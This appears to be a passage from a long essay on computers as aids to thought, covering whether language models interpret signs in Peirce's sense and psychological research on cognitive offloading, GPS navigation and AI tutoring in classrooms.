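In the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, computers served first as thinking machines and then as machines to think with. They produced proofs, which people then used to find simpler ones. People have not yet done the same with most of the Riemann proof.

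Engelbart's standard is that a person and a computer together do better than the person would alone. A mathematician who only types questions into a model that proves theorems unaided easily meets it. The standard is therefore too weak to capture what Engelbart wanted, which included new methods and skills for the person.

### Does a language model interpret signs?

A sailor has to interpret the signs in a tide table, and a language model can do some of that interpreting. If the sailor gives it the table and asks whether a boat with a deep keel can leave at nine, it may answer that the water will be too low. This answer is another sign of the same tide, and so seems to be what Peirce called an interpretant.

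Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, argue that an AI model can take part in interpretation, though they accept that it works by statistical pattern matching and has no conscious understanding. In their account, the prompt is a sign whose object includes both the user's intention and whatever the user is asking about. The interpretant is the model's processing of the prompt together with its response. The user then reads the response as a new sign and may ask something else, and the chain continues until the user is satisfied. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026) also includes computational models among possible interpreters, but as part of a formal definition and not as the conclusion of an argument.

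Thellefsen and colleagues are right that Peirce did not require consciousness. But they need some way to exclude a tide-predicting machine, which also takes in signs and produces a figure about the tide. They set conditions for successful communication, such as relevant background experience and a shared understanding of what the message meant, but the user judges whether the response conveyed the right meaning. Their account therefore shows that a model can contribute to a person's interpretation, but it doesn't clearly show that the model interprets anything by itself.

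Outside the Peircean tradition, philosophers disagree about whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can connect a model's outputs with the world without anyone having to interpret them. Peirce would not have required an intention behind every sign, since a weathercock intends nothing but is still the kind of sign he called an index. Words, however, are symbols, which depend on how people use them.

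The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose *The Symbolic Species* (1997) used Peirce's three kinds of sign to explain how language evolved, gives language models a smaller role. In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) compare a model to DNA, which preserves patterns that are useful to a cell without referring to the processes they serve. They argue that a model similarly preserves compressed patterns of human expression, which they call "fossils", and that these patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them.

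This makes a model more like a book than an interpreter, and it explains how a model can write fluently about hunger without having been hungry. But it seems that a model's output can have meaning before anybody reads it. If a model writes a correct proof on Friday and no mathematician opens the file until Monday, the symbols still have meaning over the weekend because past use had already settled what they meant, as it had for the Cretan tablets.

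The philosopher Catherine Legg takes a position between these views in *Peirce and Generative AI*, a chapter of Robert Lane's collection *Pragmatism revisited* (2026). She holds that models have learned something about meaning that earlier AI lacked, but are not yet full interpreters of signs. Early AI researchers tried to fix the meanings of words beforehand with handwritten definitions. For Peirce, a sign's meaning grows as people use it, so such definitions could only produce signs whose meaning could not grow. Later systems, like the one that Tshitoyan and colleagues trained on abstracts, turned people's use of words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen", although no writer set out to record this relationship.

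Legg thinks that this captures symbols but leaves out indices and icons, by which she means logical structures that make a contradiction impossible, not just unusual. In one example, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. That report dates from 2023, and models can now write very long proofs that Lean accepts. Lean enforces the rules, but the model still has to find steps that obey them. In a 2025 exchange with a critic, forwarded to a mailing list by Richmond (2025), Legg said that a model finds that a statement and its denial rarely occur together, but does not see that they exclude each other. It is hard to say what a model would have to do differently to show that it did see this.

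An index would connect the model's words to particular things that could prove them wrong. The critic in the 2025 exchange pointed out that models write code that runs and changes things in the world. Legg replied that a genuine connection is a continuous loop. If she saw a yellow chair turn into a yellow snake, she would react and try to revise her beliefs, but a model gets no such feedback from code that someone tests later.

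The strength of this objection depends on what people connect the model to. If someone asks for the time of high water at Boston, a model that relies only on its training may give a plausible time, but no measurement from the harbour will correct it. A model that looks up NOAA's prediction bases its answer on measurements people made there. If it also reads the tide gauge every few minutes and changes its forecast when a storm pushes the water up, it is in much the kind of loop that Legg asks for.

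Her remaining requirement is harder to meet with better equipment. On Peirce's view, meaning and truth depend on a community of inquirers who act in a shared world and correct one another, and Legg does not think current models can count as members. Ransdell's obligations of publication help explain why. OpenAI, not its model, answered for the three faulty manuscripts and withdrew them. Developers could set up a model to watch for objections to its results and post corrections. It would then do much of what Ransdell expected of an author, though it is not clear what would count as sincerity in a model.

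## What do people gain and lose by relying on external knowledge?

A sailor who asks a language model for the time of high water need not learn to read a tide table, let alone how tides work. People have worried about this kind of help at least since Plato wrote the *Phaedrus* around 370 BC. In it, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth promises King Thamus that his invention, writing, will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop using their memories, so Theuth has found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". They will read a great deal without a teacher, he says, and will have "the appearance of wisdom" while knowing very little.

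Plato made this complaint in writing, and Phaedrus immediately teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, so we can't be sure how far Plato agreed with the king. But the complaint raises two questions that psychologists can test: what people remember once the aid is gone, and what they can do while they have it. Thamus considered only the first. An aid could easily leave people remembering less but able to do more. A sailor with a tide table, for example, can plan a year of trips without memorizing any tide times.

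Psychologists call the practice that worried the king *cognitive offloading*, which means using an action or an external object to reduce the mental work a task requires. Most of their experiments on it have used computers.

### Information that people expect to find again

The psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four such experiments in *Science* in 2011. In one, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled about 30 per cent of them, compared with about 20 per cent for those who expected it to save them. Asking people to remember the statements made little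 difference.

In another of the experiments, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with dull names such as FACTS and DATA. People later recalled 23 per cent of the statements and 49 per cent of the folders, which suggests that they remembered where to look better than what they would find there. But the comparison is uneven, because people were given a cue for each folder, such as a mention of the ostrich, and had no help recalling the statements. Anyone who remembered the six names could also have guessed about a sixth of the folders correctly.

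The British Psychological Society pointed out that nobody in these experiments used the internet, and that people might have remembered just as little if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. This weakens the results as evidence about Google, which the effect is usually named after, but not as evidence for Thamus's complaint about writing in general.

The paper's first experiment, which was meant to show that hard questions make people think of computers, failed to replicate. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colours in which various words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the word's meaning were distracting them. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), repeated the experiment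 with 234 people and found no reliable slowing. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, part of an online catalogue of replications, gives a p-value of 0.45 for this attempt, meaning that if hard questions had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large nearly half the time. The attempt was one of eight failed replications among 21 experiments, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

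Sparrow objected that her participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each word, while those in the replication kept one number for a whole series of words. Camerer and colleagues thought this an implausible explanation for the failure but could not rule it out. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) therefore used a new number for every word and replaced dated words such as "modem" with ones such as "Spotify". The 89 people in its analysis were 71 milliseconds slower with internet words after easy questions and no slower after hard ones. This is the reverse of what Sparrow and colleagues predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

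So there is little reason to believe that a hard question automatically brings the internet to mind. But neither replication tested whether people forget what they expect to find again. Later experiments did, and people again remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones, but only if a practice round had shown them that the computer kept what they saved. If it had lost their work in practice, they remembered both kinds about equally well. The king was right that trust in the record matters. The forgetting also looks less like a weakness, because people made less effort to remember only when they had good reason to think they wouldn't need to.

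*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and reported a moderate effect overall. But we can't use this average to estimate how much people forget, because the comparisons measured very different things, including mental effort, search habits, brain activity and people's confidence in their own memories. Their results ranged from an effect of 0.85 standard deviations in the unexpected direction to one of 4.38 in the expected direction.

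Offloading doesn't explain every memory loss associated with using a device. Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm found that taking photographs impairs people's memories of what they photograph, even when they expect to lose the photograph and so can't have been relying on it as a record (UC Santa Cruz, 2018). Perhaps handling a camera takes attention away from the scene.

### Saving one list to learn another

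People may remember new information better when they no longer have to hold on to old information. Storm and Sean Stone tested this in experiments they published in 2015. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes how twenty students opened a computer file with a list of ten nouns, studied it for 20 seconds and closed it. They then studied a second list for 20 seconds and tried to recall it. On half of the trials, they saved the first file before moving on, and on those trials they remembered more of the second list.

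A second experiment, with 48 students, gave the same result, except that saving made no difference when the experimenters told students the saved file might not be there later. In a third experiment, described in Scientific American, saving did not help if the first file had only two words, presumably because two words are too few to interfere with learning more.

Saving a list seems to help people remember a second one because they can stop keeping the first in mind. This explanation is convincing because it accounts for why saving helps only when the first list is long enough to be a burden and the saved copy is safe. But the benefit lasted a few minutes and concerned lists of nouns. Nobody has shown that keeping appointments in a phone helps people learn other things, such as a language.

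The psychologist Dillon Murphy (2021) argues more generally for what he calls responsible forgetting. People with too much to remember can do better by forgetting the less important items, because those items compete with the important ones. Writing a list is one way to forget them safely. On this view, we cannot judge an aid by how much its users forget, since they wanted it partly so that they could forget.

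### Following directions

Satellite navigation is a harder case because it replaces a skill as well as facts. People who follow a device learn less about the route. In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk through a Japanese city using a GPS device, using a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. The GPS users later drew less accurate maps of the routes than those who had been shown the way. This is much like forgetting a saved statement, since someone with a working device doesn't need to learn the route.

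It would be more serious if years of following directions made people worse at finding their way without them. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal on two virtual mazes. In each maze, paths led out from a central platform towards mountains, trees and other landmarks, and the drivers had to learn which paths had objects at the end. They could learn where the paths lay relative to the landmarks or memorise turns. Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives tended to rely less on landmarks and to draw poorer maps of the maze.

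The connection was weak. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS use with eleven measures of performance, and 9 of the 33 correlations were significant by their test. The strongest was −0.33. A more typical one, −0.22, means GPS use accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

They also retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 on one part of a maze test. But with so few people, plausible values range from −0.91 to −0.10, and another part of the same test showed almost no correlation.

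People who are bad at finding their way may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely to explain their results, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower than others rated theirs. This argument works only if people rate themselves accurately, and the drivers' results give reason to doubt that. Those who rated their sense of direction highly learned one maze faster but then did worse when the experimenters rearranged the choice of paths.

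The wider evidence is similar. *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies, 69 per cent of which were judged to be at high risk of bias. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the surroundings and a poorer sense of direction. However, *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that these links were very weak, and that there was no significant link with how well people got from one place to another. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) describes another study in which relying on GPS made no apparent difference to how well people found their way.

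In surveys, people also report using GPS less in places they know, and most often to check traffic and travel times. As with the saved files, they seem to choose when to rely on the device. There is good evidence that GPS users fail to learn particular routes, but little evidence that they lose their general ability to navigate.

### Chatbots in the classroom

A driver wants to arrive, and learning the route is usually a bonus. But students do exercises only to learn, so an aid that gets the exercises done can defeat the purpose.

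Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others used one instructed to give hints but not the answer, and a third group practised without AI. All then took an exam without a chatbot.

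On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who had used the hint-giving version matched those who had practised alone.

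If Bastani and colleagues had looked only at the practice problems, both chatbots would have seemed a great success. But those problems measured what students could do with the chatbots' help. The results of the exam, which students took without that help, pointed in the opposite direction.

The usual explanation is that many students asked the ordinary chatbot for answers and copied them. This is probably right, but the ordinary chatbot was also correct only about half the time, whereas teachers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes. Some of the damage may therefore have come from students learning wrong methods.

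Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini for part of their mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with the tutor, and the class then discussed it. At the end, these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress, but that is partly because students in poorer countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year.

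*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied the practice website Khan Academy in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students made similarly small gains whether or not the site came with an AI tutor, and those who had the tutor seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

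### What was left for the learner to do

These differences arise partly from how much students still had to do for themselves. The Gemini tutor asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent, so students usually had to produce the next step. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that students' requests for solutions fell from 25 per cent of their questions in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. In Turkey, students with the ordinary chatbot could finish the exercises without working anything out. The students in Tennessee mostly worked as they would have without the tutor, which helps explain why it changed little.

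An older experiment supports this explanation. In 2011 Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt had students study a text about sea otters. One group drew a diagram of the text's ideas with the text in front of them, so they never had to recall it. Another group put the text away, wrote down what they could remember, and then read and recalled it again. A week later, the group that had recalled the text did better, even on questions that required drawing conclusions. This was one of the experiments that Camerer and colleagues repeated successfully.

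This explanation does not fully account for the hint-giving chatbot in Turkey, which also left work for the student but whose users learned no more than students working alone. The results may differ because the trials compared different things. The Turkish students used their chatbot for only part of each of four 90-minute sessions, while the classes in Sierra Leone averaged about fifteen hours with theirs. The Sierra Leone classes also had a lesson plan built around pairs and discussion, in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. The comparison classes had teachers with the same training but continued with ordinary lessons. The Sierra Leone trial therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not how much of the gain came from Gemini.

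The explanation is only a guess for the American university. The lower grades would fit the Turkish result if students used the tutor to get through their coursework, but an average effect on grades does not show how they used it. Even a tutor that asks excellent questions could do harm if it replaces something better, such as a study group.

Broader categories don't explain the differences either. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effect didn't differ significantly by academic subject, type of task, length of study or model version. Two students can have the same subject, task and model while one asks for hints and the other for answers, so comparing these categories could easily miss the difference that matters.

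### The appearance of wisdom

Thamus also predicted that readers would seem wiser than they were. There is some evidence that people who use the internet overestimate their own knowledge in this way. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people questions such as how a zip works. Some had to look up the explanations online, and others had to answer without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings. They are unlikely to have known more, because the experimenters had assigned people to the groups at random and reading about zips doesn't help anyone explain the weather.

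The Turkish trial is a more practical example. Students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. Solving a page of problems with help looks like good evidence that a student can solve them alone. This overconfidence makes the loss harder to fix, because someone who thinks they understand a topic has no reason to go back to it.

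### A loss of knowledge or a change in it?

One could say that offloading replaces knowledge with access to knowledge, and that this is a loss. Storm, whose experiments showed a benefit from saving files, takes this view of search engines. He told UC Santa Cruz that people who get used to Google retrieve less from their own memories, which robs them of "an important learning experience". Each time people recall something, they have a chance to connect it with other things they know. Looking everything up may leave them with unconnected facts.

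Or one could say that offloading only changes which knowledge is worth keeping in the head. Suppose it takes L seconds to learn a fact permanently and s seconds to look it up. Learning it saves time only if a person will need it more than

L/s

times. If a fact takes five minutes to learn and two minutes to find in a library, it is worth learning for anyone who will need it three times. If a phone can find it in ten seconds, it is worth learning only for someone who will need it more than thirty times. So when looking things up becomes faster, sensible people will memorise less, and they can spend the time they save on something else.

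This describes isolated facts quite well. Someone who no longer knows any telephone numbers has lost very little, provided the phone works. The experiments with trivia and word lists also fit this description. When the record was reliable, people stopped trying to remember what was in it and, in Storm and Stone's study, learned something else better.

The calculation is misleading for skills because it rests on the assumption that looking up an answer gives a person the same thing as knowing it. A student who looks up the answer to an equation has not learned to solve the next one. People mostly improve at what they practise, as the Vai readers did at the particular tasks their script required. The Turkish students who copied answers practised asking for them. They may have gained something other than the mathematics they failed to learn, such as free time or skill with chatbots, but the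 exam results did not show it.

It also leaves out knowledge that people use without deciding to. We look something up only when we realise that we need it. A doctor could have found everything Swanson read about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in a library in 1985, but would first have had to suspect a connection. Someone who remembers two facts can be reminded of one by the other without searching for either. This benefit is hard to measure because no one records the connections that people miss.

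Relying on external knowledge seems to be a loss when it replaces skills that a person will need without the aid, or knowledge that helps them notice things. For most other facts, it seems to be a change rather than a loss. Many cases are mixed. A driver who relies on a navigation device instead of learning the way to the airport has made a reasonable choice, but won't know the way if the battery runs out during the trip.

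### What one must know to look something up

People do learn new things from books, so Socrates goes too far when he says in the *Phaedrus* that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows what they are about. But the less a reader already knows, the less they can usually get from a book. In 1988 Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave 64 schoolchildren an account of half an inning of baseball. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball remembered and understood it better than good readers who knew little. The text left out what a fan would take for granted, as the laser physicists' diagrams left out the length of a wire.

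Background knowledge also helps people search. In 2009 the Microsoft researchers Ryen White, Susan Dumais and Jaime Teevan compared the web searches of experts and non-experts in medicine, law, finance and computing. When searching in their own field, the experts used more technical words, went to different sites and succeeded more often. A sailor who knows the term "storm surge" can find out in a minute why the harbour flooded when the tide table predicted low water, while someone who doesn't know it might spend much longer reading about how the Moon affects tides.

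Chatbots have made this part easier, because they can usually supply the right term in reply to a vague description. They have done less to help people judge the answer. Suppose a misprinted tide table gives high water at 9.14 and again at 15.39. Someone who knows that high waters at that port come about twelve hours and twenty-five minutes apart will see at once that one of the times must be wrong, and will probably guess that the second should be 21.39. They need to know only the general pattern, which takes a few minutes to learn and applies to every page of the table.

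In a 2019 experiment, Mark LaCour and colleagues gave students an on-screen calculator that sometimes displayed wrong answers. When the answers were 15 per cent too high, very few students became suspicious. Students who were better with numbers used the calculator just as much as the others, but were more likely to notice that something was wrong. Their knowledge made them better at using the calculator, though this would not have shown if the calculator had always been right.

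The trial in Sierra Leone may be another example. The benefit of the Gemini lessons rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in students' starting mathematics scores. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a student one below gained only about 0.06. Stronger students may have been able to make better use of the tutor's questions. But Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers also held the weaker students back, and the trial did not separate these effects. Gong and Yang similarly write that people who know more are less susceptible to the effects of internet use, but they report no test of this.

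Knowing a subject is not always enough to judge a source about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely, and they often trusted it because of an official-looking name or a tidy list of references. The fact-checkers, whose knowledge was mostly about how websites come to look trustworthy, soon left the page and searched for what other people said about the organisation behind it. They reached better conclusions in less time, although the historians were highly trained in judging documents.

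That method works less well on a chatbot's answer, because there may be no organisation to check except the company that built the model, and no other page that discusses the answer. A user can ask for sources and read them, or work through the reasoning. A student in the Turkish trial who received a wrong solution would have had to work through the reasoning, which would have required much of the mathematics that the exercise was supposed to teach.
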